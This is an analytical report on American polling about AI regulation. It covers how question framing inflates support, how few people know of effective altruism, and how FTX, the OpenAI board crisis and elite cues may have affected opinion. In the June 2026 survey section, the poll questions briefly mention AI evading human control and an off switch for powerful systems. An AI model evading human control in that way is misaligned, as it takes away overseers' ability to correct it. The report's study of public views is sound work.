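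Support for the bill was less firm than the headline figures suggest. In July, 59% backed the bill, but only 47% of the same sample wanted their legislators to vote for it, and 38% were unsure. Opposition was also lower on the second question, at 15% rather than 20%, so the bill kept its three-to-one lead among people who gave an opinion. The institute then asked whether the bill was too aggressive, just right or not aggressive enough, apparently without a "not sure" answer, and 60% called it just right. Many of them must have been unsure on the previous question, and "just right" is an easy choice for someone with no opinion. In the same sample, 47% said that their own legislator's support for the bill would make no difference to how they voted.

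Ball and the institute then asked voters whose arguments they agreed with. Supporters led by 54% to 28% after a longer exchange, and by 48% to 33% after voters saw a list of who stood on each side. The share of Democrats agreeing with supporters fell from 68% to 61%, and then to 50% after the list, while the share of Republicans went from 53% to 46% to 47%. The listed supporters included Elon Musk, two famous AI scientists and a large union. The opponents included two Democrats, former Speaker of the House Nancy Pelosi and San Francisco mayor London Breed. Since the list lowered support by 11 points among Democrats and barely changed it among Republicans, those two names probably reduced support more than the arguments that came with them.

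### The June 2026 survey and its eight framings

The AI Policy Institute has a declared interest in these results. It was set up to advocate oversight to guard against catastrophic risks, and it says its mission includes shaping public opinion as well as gauging it, and using polls to press lawmakers to act. But it publishes its questions in full, so readers can check its claims against them.

On 10 and 11 June 2026 the institute surveyed 1,007 likely voters from opt-in panels supplied by Cint Exchange. It weighted the answers by gender, race, education, age and 2024 vote, and gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. As evidence that the panels are sound, it notes that YouGov repeated some of the institute's questions in 2023 and got similar answers. YouGov also relies on volunteers, so the comparison could not reveal a bias that volunteer panels share.

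The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) compares eight ways of asking about federal oversight of advanced AI. The last column below comes from the wording in the institute's *AI Toplines* (2026).

| Choice or proposal | For oversight | Against | Objection that voters read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | None |
| A law requiring companies to test their most powerful systems before release | 71% | 13% | Slower innovation, too much government control |
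| Focus on safety review or on AI opportunity | 69% | 19% | The need to stay ahead of foreign competitors |
| Formal review, as for new drugs, or a light touch | 68% | 20% | Red tape, slower innovation |
| Required or voluntary review | 65% | 22% | None |
| A formal review process before release | 65% | 19% | Red tape, slower innovation, too much government control |
| Government-led or company-led standards | 62% | 24% | Companies understand the technology best |
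| National-security testing by government experts | 59% | 23% | Too much government influence, slower American development |

The AI Policy Institute concedes in its web summary that "the size of the oversight majority depends on the question." The institute writes that its central questions put the counterargument next to the regulation, but the question behind its best-known result, 78% to 8%, did not. Voters chose between "no regulation", under which users would carry all responsibility for illegal activity, and "regulatory guardrails" to stop AI from creating bioweapons or evading human control. They read a reason for the guardrails and nothing about cost, delay or China. In the six questions that included an objection, support ranged from 59% to 71% and averaged 66%.

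The institute's highest figures come from statements to which voters could answer only that they agreed, disagreed or were unsure. 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems, and 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show that they can control it. 84% agreed with a statement that asserted a serious risk of losing control and asked Congress to address it, which left no suitable answer for people who doubted the risk but wanted Congress to look into it. Agreement bias favours all three statements, and none of them mentions a drawback. Support was 55%, with 26% opposed, when the institute asked about a shared international standard on risks including loss of control and included the objection that China would carry on without restrictions.

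An Associated Press-NORC poll has a similar weakness, though no advocate was behind it. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten adults rated it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. People rated each goal separately, so they could rate many of them highly without having to choose between them. Still, only about half rated promoting innovation that highly, and slightly fewer did so for competing with China, so people weren't simply calling everything important.

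Support for a ban depended largely on the alternative. The temporary ban would have made it illegal to build systems more powerful than today's until research had shown them to be safe. When the alternative was no regulation, voters chose the ban by 63% to 17%. When the alternative was mandatory standards, 66% preferred the standards and 21% the ban. About 42% of voters therefore chose the ban only when the alternative was no regulation, so it is a misreading to quote the 63% as support for stopping AI development.

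Opinion on data centres followed the same pattern, less dramatically. A ban on new ones in the voter's community had 57% support when the alternative was data centres without AI rules. Support fell to 38%, against 47% for the alternative, when the data centres' AI systems had to meet safety, security and job-protection requirements. The institute also writes that majorities of both parties accept a local data centre if it comes with guardrails, citing 72% of Democrats and 76% of Republicans, but the only alternative in that question was an unregulated data centre. When the alternative was a ban, Republicans preferred the regulated centre by 54% to 29%, while Democrats split evenly at 44%. So some opponents of data centres would accept them with rules, while others would still prefer a ban.

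### Evidence from academic surveys

An experiment can separate what people want from how a pollster describes it. For *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025, including 2,012 in the United States. Respondents first received a short account of AI's benefits and risks. They then saw pairs of hypothetical proposals for regulating AI and chose the better one in each pair, so they could not simply agree with everything. Each proposal aimed at either safety or innovation, put either governments or technology companies in charge, and worked at either the national or the international level. Varying these features let the researchers work out how much each one attracted people.

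People chose proposals that aimed at safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals that aimed at innovation, or roughly 56% of the time against 44%. This gap is much smaller than 78% to 8%, partly because of the study's design. If the features were drawn independently, both proposals had the same aim in half of the pairs, so the aim could not affect the choice. An overall figure of 56% then implies that about 62% chose safety when the aims differed (half of 50% plus half of 62% is 56%). That is close to the lower end of the results from the AI Policy Institute's framings. The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States.

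The preference for governments over companies was only about a quarter as strong as the preference for safety. It held in the United States, but across all seven countries people had no clear preference between governments and companies for AI in the workplace. Americans also had no clear preference between national and international rules. Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs cared less about safety relative to innovation than everyone else, and more about having the government in charge. Every proposal in the experiment was a form of regulation, so the choices don't measure how many people would rather have none. The ratings give some evidence on this, since even the less popular features averaged above the neutral point.

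Using the AIMS survey, Bullock and colleagues found that age, gender, income, politics and other background characteristics explained only 6% to 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI or banning its most advanced forms. Adding trust in government, AI companies and AI itself raised that to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. Perceived risk was the strongest predictor. People one standard deviation more worried than average were about half a standard deviation more supportive of slowing AI, other things being equal. Some of this link may come from agreement bias, because people who agree with everything will agree both that AI is dangerous and that the government should slow it. Bullock and colleagues ran a statistical check for this kind of distortion and found it below the usual warning level, but they call the result only suggestive.

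They report that people who trust the government more are more willing to support restrictions on AI, when trust in companies, trust in AI and perceived risk are held constant. In the raw data, the correlation between their index of trust in government and support for slowing AI is about zero (−0.05), and with the plain question about trusting governments it is negative (−0.28). This is because people who trust the government also tend to trust AI companies, and people who trust the companies see less need to slow them down. Many supporters of regulation therefore have little trust in the government that would regulate AI.

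### Who should write the rules

The Pew figures mentioned earlier show that much of the doubt about the government is partisan. The share of people with little or no confidence in the government rose only five points between 2024 and 2026, to 67%, but Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that it rose from 54% to 74% among Democrats and fell from 70% to 61% among Republicans. The presidency passed from Joe Biden to Donald Trump in between, and confidence in the government as a regulator seems to depend on which party is in power. Companies did only somewhat better, with 59% lacking confidence in them in both years.

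The same suspicion may explain why Democrats in the AI Policy Institute's survey were more likely than Republicans to support government-led standards in general (67% to 61%) but less likely to support national-security testing (56% to 65%). The testing question described tests that the federal government was already arranging with AI companies, and a Democrat in 2026 could want tests without wanting this administration to run them.

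Much of the apparent disagreement over who should regulate AI comes from polls that make voters pick one regulator. When Fox News did this in December 2025, the industry, the states and Congress came out almost level, while 11% chose the president and about one in ten wanted no regulation, Balara reported. Five months later, Fox asked about each possible regulator separately, and 54% said the technology industry should have a great deal of responsibility, 51% said so of the federal government and 39% of state governments, Balara found. Julie Durham, a Republican from Toccoa, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that companies and the government should both be accountable: "I think it's got to be dual."

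Describing the regulator favourably also raises support. A Harvard CAPS/Harris poll found 74% in favour of regulation by a "bipartisan" government agency, according to MediaPost's *Poll* (2026). The word addresses the fear that the other party will control the agency. But Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found less support for a new federal agency for AI. Although 66% wanted more regulation, only 33% named such an agency when voters could name the three bodies they trusted most, while 48% named independent experts outside government and industry. AI companies and an international organisation were each named by 21%, and 17% trusted none of the bodies on the list.

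The rival California polls also differed on whether the state or the federal government should handle AI policy. Bold Decision asked where AI policy would be best addressed, and voters preferred the federal government to the state by 51% to 25%. Ball and the institute asked whether California should take the lead if Congress did nothing, and 47% said yes, while 34% wanted only the federal government to act. The same voters could hold both views, preferring a federal law but accepting a state one in the meantime.

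### What survives the counterarguments

About six or seven in ten voters still support binding safety requirements for the most powerful AI systems after reading that such rules would bring red tape, slow innovation or help foreign competitors. A majority also supported them in a poll question that an opponent helped to write. The most quoted polls find support ten or twenty points higher, largely because their questions mention no drawbacks. Support for banning more powerful AI mostly disappears when voters can choose rules instead. Support for any particular regulator is weak and changes with the party in power.

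Support for a specific bill falls somewhere in between. In California, support held up when voters heard arguments against the bill, but dropped below half once they saw which politicians opposed it. Opponents of AI rules therefore have little need to argue against safety testing, which is popular. They can more easily talk about the agency that would run the tests, the startups that might pay for them, and the well-known Democrats or Republicans who oppose the bill.

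## Whether the damage reached ordinary voters

Democrats in California became less supportive of an AI safety bill after reading a list of opponents that included Nancy Pelosi. Voters evidently care who supports or opposes a bill, so the scandals around effective altruism might have reduced public support for AI rules somewhat. This could have happened directly, if voters knew of the movement, thought worse of it after FTX or the OpenAI crisis, and supported the rules it favoured less as a result. It could also have happened through elite cues, the signals from trusted politicians or public figures that voters use to form an opinion. A Republican in Ohio who hears a senator he likes mock "AI doomers" may turn against AI rules without learning what effective altruism is.

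### How many Americans know of effective altruism

Awareness of effective altruism is hard to poll because people who have never heard of it can guess from the name that it has to do with helping people well, and many would rather guess than look ignorant.

Rethink Priorities tried to get around this in April 2022, seven months before FTX collapsed. It showed 6,130 Americans a long list of terms and asked which ones they had heard of. Those who ticked effective altruism then had to explain it in their own words, and the researchers graded the explanations. A "permissive" pass required only a broadly accurate answer, even if vague. A "stringent" pass required a detail that someone was unlikely to give without having come across the movement, such as a reference to choosing charities by evidence or to the philosopher Peter Singer. Rethink Priorities' *How many people have heard of effective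 altruism* estimates that 6.7% of adults would have earned at least a permissive pass and 2.6% a stringent one.

Even those figures were probably too high. The list also included "gastronomic realism", a term so obscure that almost nobody could have heard of it. Only 2.8% of the whole sample claimed to know it, but 10.4% of those who passed the stringent test did. Rethink suspected that some of them had looked up effective altruism before explaining it, and in later surveys it discounted definitions copied from websites.

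The numbers were lower with tighter checks. In the second round of its Pulse survey, between February and April 2025, Rethink Priorities asked about 5,600 adults a similar question. It estimated that 12% of adults would claim to have heard of effective altruism, but 8% also claimed to have heard of "Globally Neutral Advocacy", which the researchers had made up. Between 1% and 2% passed the permissive check and fewer than 1% passed the stringent one, much the same as in the summer of 2024.

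YouGov (2023) got a far higher figure in October 2023, as Sam Bankman-Fried's trial began. It found that 22% of Americans were familiar with effective altruism, including about a third of those whose highest qualification was a college degree. The poll asked only whether people were familiar with it, with the options "yes", "no" and "not sure". *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* disputed the result, using a survey Rethink ran in the same week. About 16% of Rethink's respondents claimed to know the term (interval 13% to 20%), which is not far below YouGov's figure, but the share dropped to 3% after the permissive check and to about 1% after the stringent one. Rethink noticed that some people had confused the term with ideas from evolutionary biology, such as reciprocal altruism. Nearly all of the gap between the two pollsters' estimates therefore comes from the checking.

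YouGov had also asked the question days after FTX went bankrupt. *Cryptocurrency, Charity, and Wealth* (2022) reports that 28% of respondents were familiar with the movement, compared with 22% a year later. Real knowledge of a movement is unlikely to drop by a fifth in the year before its most notorious donor goes on trial, so many of the 28% had probably seen the phrase in that week's news or were guessing.

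| Survey | Dates | Claimed to know EA | Permissive check | Stringent check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities | April 2022 | 19% | 6.7% | 2.6% |
| YouGov | 18–21 November 2022 | 28% | No check | No check |
| YouGov | 4–10 October 2023 | 22% | No check | No check |
| *Are 1 in 5 Americans familiar with EA* | 6 October 2023 | 16% | 3% | About 1% |
| Rethink Priorities' *Pulse*, first round | July–September 2024 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |
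| Rethink Priorities, second round | February–April 2025 | 12% | 1–2% | Under 1% |

Rethink changed its checks between surveys, so the fall from 6.7% to between 1% and 2% does not mean that people forgot about effective altruism. Neither scandal made the movement much better known. Rethink polled several times between May 2022 and October 2023 and saw no dramatic increase, and its 2024 and 2025 surveys came after the OpenAI crisis. At such low levels, a change of about a point would be hard to detect.

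The checks can also miss people, such as someone who read an article about effective altruism in 2022, forgot nearly all of it, and could not explain the term well enough for Rethink to count them. But a person who can say nothing about a movement is unlikely to oppose a law on AI testing because of it. Rethink's closeness to effective altruism is also not much of a worry here, because finding that almost nobody has heard of the movement is not favorable to the movement.

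### What the public learned from the scandals

Days after FTX's bankruptcy, 59% of Americans told YouGov that they had heard at least a little about it. By the week before Christmas, 71% had heard about Bankman-Fried's arrest, and 36% viewed him unfavourably and 16% favourably, according to YouGov (2022).

The lesson people drew seems to have been about cryptocurrency. YouGov found that the share who thought most or nearly all crypto companies were scams rose from 25% in July 2022 to 29% just after the collapse and 34% in October 2023. In December 2022, 46% supported more regulation of the industry. Support was 55% among Democrats, 50% among Republicans and 66% among people who had heard a lot about the arrest, though people who follow such news closely may already have wanted tighter rules. Still, a fraud that leaves voters wanting more regulation of the fraudster's industry gives them no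 obvious reason to want less regulation of AI.

Few people connected FTX with effective altruism. In the first Pulse round, in 2024, Rethink Priorities interviewed 4,890 adults, and nine alluded to FTX when explaining effective altruism. All nine viewed the movement negatively. Students, who are more exposed to the movement than most people, were only a little more likely to make the connection. *How has FTX’s collapse affected public perception of EA*, a post on the movement's forum, reports that Rethink interviewed students between November 2022 and February 2023 and found 233 who had come across effective altruism, of whom 13 mentioned FTX or Bankman-Fried. (The post first gave 18 and later corrected the number, but not the percentage beside it.) The post also puts the share of aware adults who did not mention FTX at about 99%. That is very unlikely to be right for people who passed the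 awareness checks, since nine of the 50 to 100 who passed them in the 2024 survey brought it up.

Three weeks before the trial, Bankman-Fried's lawyers wanted to screen potential jurors for bias against effective altruism as well as crypto, according to *Sam Bankman-Fried’s lawyers want to screen potential jurors for bias against crypto* (Schwartz, 2023). On Rethink's estimates, two or three people in a pool of 100 average Americans would have known what effective altruism was. A Manhattan pool would probably have included a few more, because awareness rises with education and income.

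The OpenAI crisis involved a much better-known company, but the people in it were no better known. In spring 2025, 62% of adults told Rethink Priorities that they had heard of OpenAI, and 18% that they had heard of Sam Altman. A year later, Verasight's *Many Americans don't know who Sam Altman is* (2026) found that 31% were not familiar with him and another 24% had no view either way. If so many people don't know Altman, the outside directors who dismissed him, and their ties to effective altruism, must be unknown to nearly everyone.

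The AI Policy Institute's *Americans Believe Sam Altman Saga Underscores Need for Government Regulations* reports that a majority of Americans polled on 29 and 30 November 2023, a week after Altman's return, said the affair had increased the need for AI regulation. The institute wanted that answer, and its director used the result to call for "aggressive public policy interventions". Even so, the finding fits the crypto polls, in which trouble at a company made people more willing to regulate its industry. OpenAI's next quarrel over safety seems to have hurt the company too. In the institute's 2024 poll, taken after OpenAI disbanded its long-term AI safety team, 52% of Americans viewed the company unfavourably, while most viewed Microsoft and Google favourably.

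### What the few who know the movement think of it

Most people who know effective altruism like it. In the 2025 survey, 65% to 70% of those who passed Rethink's checks felt positive about it and 20% to 28% felt negative, depending on the check. On YouGov's looser question, 81% of people who said they were familiar with the philosophy approved of it.

FTX does seem to have damaged effective altruism's reputation within this small group. Among people with a stringent pass, those who had heard of FTX gave the movement an average rating of 4.4, compared with 5.6 among those who had not. With a permissive pass, the averages were 4.5 and 5.5. Gaps that large would rarely arise by chance, but hearing of FTX may not have caused them. People who follow financial news differ in many ways from people who don't, and Rethink pointed out that people who already disliked the movement might be glad of a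 concrete example.

A survey of effective altruists suggests that the scandal could do damage among people who knew about the link. In December 2022, Rethink asked them to rate their satisfaction with the movement before and after the collapse. Of the 951 who gave both ratings, 43% were less satisfied afterwards, 53% were equally satisfied and 4% were more satisfied. Most of those whose rating fell lowered it by one point out of ten. Surveys of the general public before and after the collapse found no such fall. Attitudes among people aware of effective altruism may even have improved, though this finding comes from the post with the muddled figures. Rethink said in late 2023 that it had not published some of its work on attitudes after FTX because it lacked capacity.

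For everybody else, the closest evidence is how people react when they first hear the movement described. At the end of the 2025 survey, Rethink told respondents who had never heard of effective altruism that it uses evidence to do good, and that it mostly supports charities working on global poverty, factory farming or long-term risks such as AI. 57% reacted positively, 36% neutrally and 7% negatively. An opponent would describe the movement less kindly, starting with Bankman-Fried, so the result shows only that the ideas themselves don't put many people off. Positive reactions had dropped since the previous summer, from 73% to 67% among Democrats and from 59% to 50% among Republicans. FTX is an unlikely cause, since these respondents did not know the movement and the collapse was more than two years old.

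### The largest loss the direct route could explain

These figures set an upper limit on how far support could have fallen through the direct route. At the high end of both estimates, 2% of adults know effective altruism and 28% of those dislike it, which is about 0.6% of all adults (0.02 × 0.28 = 0.0056). If all of them had favoured AI regulation and stopped because of the scandals, support would have fallen by about 0.6 points.

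No ordinary poll could detect a change of 0.56 points from a starting level of 72%. Even with perfectly random samples, two polls would need about 49,000 interviews each.

The true loss must have been even smaller. Some of the people who dislike effective altruism disliked it before FTX, some never favoured AI regulation, and some can surely dislike the movement and still want safety tests. The raw counts also suggest a small loss. The nine people who brought up FTX in 2024 were more than half of those who knew effective altruism and viewed it negatively, so at most 17 of 4,890 people, or 0.35%, knew it and viewed it negatively.

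The ceiling would be higher if Rethink's checks were far too strict. It rises to 1.9% using the 6.7% from 2022, and to 3.4% if all 12% who claimed to know the movement in 2025 really did. With YouGov's 22%, of whom 19% did not say they approved, it reaches 4.2%, about the smallest change that two polls of 1,000 people could detect. Even then, everyone who disapproved or was unsure would have had to stop supporting AI regulation.

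The calculation covers only people who know effective altruism by name. Somebody who has never heard of it can still have seen a few "doomers", the dismissive word for people who warn that AI may end humanity, on television and grown tired of them. Rethink Priorities' questions about the movement would miss that dislike. Its questions about AI offer some reassurance. In the summer of 2024, Rethink asked people how much they agreed with three positions: that advanced AI could endanger humanity and warrants research, regulation or even a pause; that bias and privacy deserve more attention than speculative harms; and that developers should speed AI up to get its benefits. Agreement was strongest with the warning about danger to humanity. Rethink estimated that about 73% of adults would agree with it more than with the case for speed. People who wanted the focus on bias and privacy also tended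 to accept the warning (a correlation of 0.49, where 1 is a perfect match), so most of them were not rejecting the "doomers'" argument. But these questions were about ideas, and a voter can share a fear while being tired of the people who voice it.

The ceiling also doesn't measure how strongly people support regulation. A young engineer who would once have volunteered for an AI safety campaign, but now stays home because of FTX, would still tell a pollster that she favours the rules. People like her are more common among the educated 25-to-45-year-olds who know the movement best. She may matter more to the advocates than many of the voters who never heard of the scandal.

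### How elite cues work

The political scientist John Zaller gave the standard account of how politicians and commentators shape public opinion in *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). On his account, most people have a jumble of half-formed considerations about any issue instead of a settled opinion. They pick these up from the news and public figures, and people who pay more attention to politics pick up more of them. They tend to reject a message when they can tell it conflicts with their values or comes from the other side. When a pollster asks, they answer from whatever considerations come to mind first.

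Zaller's theory predicts that when leaders of both parties support a policy, the people who follow politics most closely will support it most, whichever party they belong to. When the leaders split, it predicts that attentive Democrats and Republicans will move apart, while people who ignore politics will hardly change their views. Zaller found both patterns in American opinion on the Vietnam War. In the mid-1960s, attentive liberals and conservatives both backed the war more than inattentive people did. By 1970 many prominent liberals opposed it, and attentive liberals had turned against it too, while most attentive conservatives had not.

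For the advocates' damaged reputation to reduce their public support in this way, some elites had to turn against them because of effective altruism, FTX or the OpenAI board. Those elites then had to express their hostility publicly, and voters who trusted them had to hear it and accept it. A voter influenced this way might oppose an AI bill because "it's a Silicon Valley cult thing" without being able to name the cult, and none of Rethink's checks would detect him.

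The technology investors who attacked the advocates most loudly were increasingly close to Donald Trump, so Republican voters are the most likely to have heard hostile messages. If those messages weakened support for AI rules, Republican support should have fallen relative to Democratic support after 2023.

### What happened to opinion in each party

Republicans became less worried about AI between 2023 and 2025, while Democrats became more worried. In *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life*, Anderson and Bishop (2025) break down by party the answers to Pew's long-running question on concern about AI. The share of Republicans and Republican-leaning independents who were more concerned than excited fell from 59% in 2023 to 50% in June 2025. Among Democrats and Democratic-leaning independents, it rose from 31% in 2021 to 46% in 2023 and 51% in June 2025.

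The national total barely moved because the changes within the two parties cancelled out. If the parties are about equal in size, their averages are 52.5% in 2023 and 50.5% in 2025, close to Pew's published totals of 52% and 50%. Both shifts are probably real. The 2025 poll included about 2,500 people from each party, and the 2023 poll was at least as large, so chance alone would not usually produce a change of about 4 points within a party.

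The total held steady, which counts against a large direct effect of the scandals but can't rule out a partisan one. The fall among Republicans doesn't clearly point to the advocates' reputation, though, because the presidency changed hands between the two polls. Republicans may have relaxed about AI under Trump, who championed it, while Democrats started to worry. The change of president seems to have affected confidence in the government as a regulator in the same way. In March 2025, Anderson and Bishop report, Democrats were more willing to trust the European Union to regulate AI effectively (54%) than their own country (36%), while Republicans trusted the United States much more than the European Union. Voters were plainly judging regulators by political loyalty, but they were judging a president and a foreign bloc that they had heard of.

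Democrats' growing worry about AI also counts against the idea that the scandals themselves made voters less worried. In 2022, 7.2% of Democrats and 4.3% of Republicans passed Rethink's permissive check for awareness of effective altruism, so Democrats had more opportunity to be put off by what they learned about it.

The parties were closer together on support for rules than on worry about AI. In April 2025, 58% of Americans wanted the government to regulate AI strictly, including 66% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans, according to Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues in *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. Majorities of both parties, 60% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans, also said that AI would threaten the future of humanity, the fear at the centre of the advocates' case. Eichen and colleagues conclude that the parties are "of one mind" on regulation, partly because party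 made no significant difference once they controlled for race, education, gender, income, ideology and age. That phrase understates a 12-point gap, and because most conservatives are Republicans, controlling for ideology can hide much of the difference that party leaders might make. Still, a majority of Republicans favoured strict rules after technology investors had spent a year and a half ridiculing the people who proposed them. Ten months later, a Vanderbilt University poll found 61% of Republicans and 56% of Democrats in favour of regulating AI, as Axios reported in *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations*.

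| Poll | Date | What respondents supported | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | 2025 | Keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even at the cost of speed | 88% | 79% |
| Eichen and colleagues | April 2025 | Strict government regulation of AI | 66% | 54% |
| Axios | February 2026 | Regulating AI | 56% | 61% |
| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | Government-led standards | 67% | 61% |
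| AI Policy Institute | June 2026 | National-security testing by government experts | 56% | 65% |
| The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (Georgia only) | October 2026 | The US government doing more to regulate AI | 82% | 61% |

The polls' questions differ too much to show a trend, and the Vanderbilt gap is small enough to be due to chance. Every poll found a Republican majority for regulation, with support usually but not always higher among Democrats. Some partisan divide also existed before the OpenAI crisis, since Republicans in Pew's 2023 poll were about 14 points more likely than Democrats to fear too much regulation.

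Eight months after the OpenAI crisis, reducing the risks of AI had not become a partisan cause. When Rethink Priorities asked people to rate the importance of various causes in the summer of 2024, Democrats and Republicans gave AI risk nearly the same rating. They also agreed on cancer research, which both rated at about 9. On climate change, after Republican leaders had spent decades telling their voters that the danger was exaggerated, Democrats gave an average rating of 8.7 and Republicans 5.8.

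### Why Republicans got mixed signals

One reason may be that Republican voters heard their own side disagree. Investors such as Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, whom Trump made his adviser on AI, ridiculed predictions of catastrophe and argued that heavy regulation would cost the country its lead. Populists such as Steve Bannon and Senator Josh Hawley distrusted the technology companies and fought the proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Eichen and colleagues note that state attorneys general and legislators of both parties also opposed the moratorium, as did 17 Republican governors. Republicans in a state such as Arkansas could have heard the president's allies and their own governor take opposite sides.

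On Zaller's account, such a voter holds considerations on both sides, and nothing marks either as the other party's view. He is likely to answer a pollster much as he would have before, drawing on general feelings about big companies, government and new technology. That would explain why Republican support for regulation held up while worry about AI declined. It would also mean that the advocates owed some of their Republican support to populists who had little else in common with them.

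Cues from investors are a plausible but untested explanation for the fall in concern among Republicans. A better test would compare Republicans who follow politics closely with those who don't. If the explanation is right, concern should have fallen more among those who follow politics closely. If concern didn't fall more in that group, a cause that reaches everyone, such as growing familiarity with chatbots, becomes more likely. Anderson and Bishop break the trend down only by party, not by attention to politics.

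### How far the evidence supports "only through elites"

The evidence is strong that the scandals did not directly weaken voters' support for AI regulation. Most Americans had heard of FTX, but hardly any knew of its tie to effective altruism, and even assumptions that favor a large effect imply a loss of support too small to matter. When the public did draw lessons from the scandals, it seems to have concluded that crypto and AI companies need more supervision.

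The evidence against an indirect effect on voters is much weaker than the evidence against a direct one. The Pew trend does not show how much of the nine-point fall in Republican concern came from the change of president, from experience with chatbots, or from investors' attacks on "doomers". If those attacks did contribute, the damage to the advocates' reputation began among elites, as the elite claim holds, but also reached some voters, and the claim that voters noticed little would be partly wrong. The safer conclusion is that the scandals had no measurable direct effect on public support but may have had a modest indirect one among Republicans.

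We cannot infer the size of that indirect effect from steady or rising support, because polls do not measure what support would have been without the damage. If news of deepfakes and job losses would have raised demand for regulation to 76% by September 2024, but hostile cues lowered it by 4 points, YouGov would still have recorded 72%. A 20-point loss is less plausible, because support would otherwise have had to reach 92%.

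An experiment could measure the direct effect by describing a rule to two randomly assigned groups and mentioning its effective altruist backers to only one. To measure the indirect effect, the message would have to come from a politician the respondents trust, because most of them would hear about the backers that way.

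## How the damage worked among officials, funders and technology leaders

Officials, funders and technology executives were far more likely than ordinary voters to know what effective altruism was. Rethink Priorities estimated that 1% to 2% of American adults were actually aware of it, and has suggested, based on its work at elite American universities, that average awareness there may be over 10%. Graduates of those universities hold many of the jobs in Senate offices, think tanks and AI companies.

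Even if only 10% of the people in a profession know the movement, an office of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.9²⁰), and one person who knows it can tell the rest. If 1.5% know it, the chance is 26%. The real figures will differ because colleagues aren't a random sample. Some specialists still knew little about the movement. Dan deBeaubien, who led AI research at the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training company, told VentureBeat in early 2024 that it was "a force", but he seemed to think it was a group concerned with ethical AI and not to know how much it worried about catastrophe.

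For the advocates' ties to effective altruism to hurt them, four things had to happen. Officials, funders and technology leaders had to learn of the ties, and opponents had to turn the ties into a label. The label then had to change who would meet, hire, fund or appear beside the advocates, and their proposals had to lose sponsors as a result. There is plenty of evidence for the first two steps but little for the last.

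### How the money became known

In October 2023, eleven months after FTX collapsed and five weeks before the OpenAI crisis, Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (Bordelon, 2023). It reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The money went through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that Open Philanthropy had in effect created in 2022. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, relied on three senators to lead on AI legislation, and each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing scheme for AI developers, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

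Bordelon also reported on grants to think tanks. The RAND Corporation, which advises the government on defence and other subjects, received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy in 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity. Its chief executive, Jason Matheny, had just joined the trust that would choose some of Anthropic's directors. A RAND researcher, Jeff Alstott, had drafted a plan for licensing advanced AI and said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers of both parties. In an email that April, he asked the recipients to keep the document and his name off the public internet. RAND said he did so because the draft was not final.

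Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have a policy interest. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted "full disclosure of where these folks are coming from". He asked people to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy staff through a seemingly independent foundation.

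Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that the fellowship did not pursue particular policies or screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and called it misguided to think the funders or grantees were after money. Both men pointed to other groups that pay for technology fellows in Congress, a practice federal law allows. But an Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also said no particular worldview was expected.

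Skaggs's demand for disclosure is the best of these criticisms, because it holds whether or not advanced AI is dangerous. Levine's point about money does not answer it, because a funder with firm views on AI rules has an interest in the outcome even if it makes no money from it. But Horizon listed its fellows' placements on its own website, and the evidence that they shaped laws was modest. Bordelon cited a statement on an Open Philanthropy page that fellows would help draft legislation, and photographs of two of them at a Senate forum. The offices of Blumenthal and Martin Heinrich said that the senators made their own decisions.

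Politico's second long report, *DC vs. Silicon Valley*, came out at the end of December 2023, six weeks after the OpenAI crisis, and covered effective altruists' social customs as much as their money. It described polyamory, a habit of going by three initials (as Bankman-Fried did), and a group house in Northwest Washington where young members of the movement lived together. Even officials who had skipped the earlier story about salaries could remember these details. Nancy Connell, a biosecurity researcher at Rutgers University, called the movement a cult.

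The reporting also changed what other journalists noticed. In VentureBeat's *The widening web of effective altruism in AI security*, a reporter who had just written about Anthropic and RAND described reading a Politico article, then searching the EA Forum and finding several connections the reporter had not known about or had forgotten.

### How the connection became a label

Marc Andreessen, whose venture capital firm invests in AI companies, called AI risk a cult before Politico published its reports. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World* (June 2023), he wrote that it had "developed into a cult" and that its wealthy donors had until recently included Bankman-Fried. He borrowed an economist's story about Prohibition, in which sincere Baptists campaign against alcohol and bootleggers profit from the ban. In his version, the Baptists were people who truly feared AI, and the bootleggers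 were executives who stood to gain from rules that kept out smaller rivals. Three days after Politico's October report, he published *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, in which he argued that slowing AI would lead to deaths and that letting people die whom AI could have saved was a form of murder. That objection did not depend on who funded the advocates.

At an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, Vice President J.D. Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future. He also told governments to be suspicious when a very large company asks for safety regulation, since the rules might serve the company better than the public. Deborah Raji, a Berkeley AI researcher who studies harm to marginalised groups, had made nearly the same point to Politico in 2023, when she said that licensing would entrench the biggest firms.

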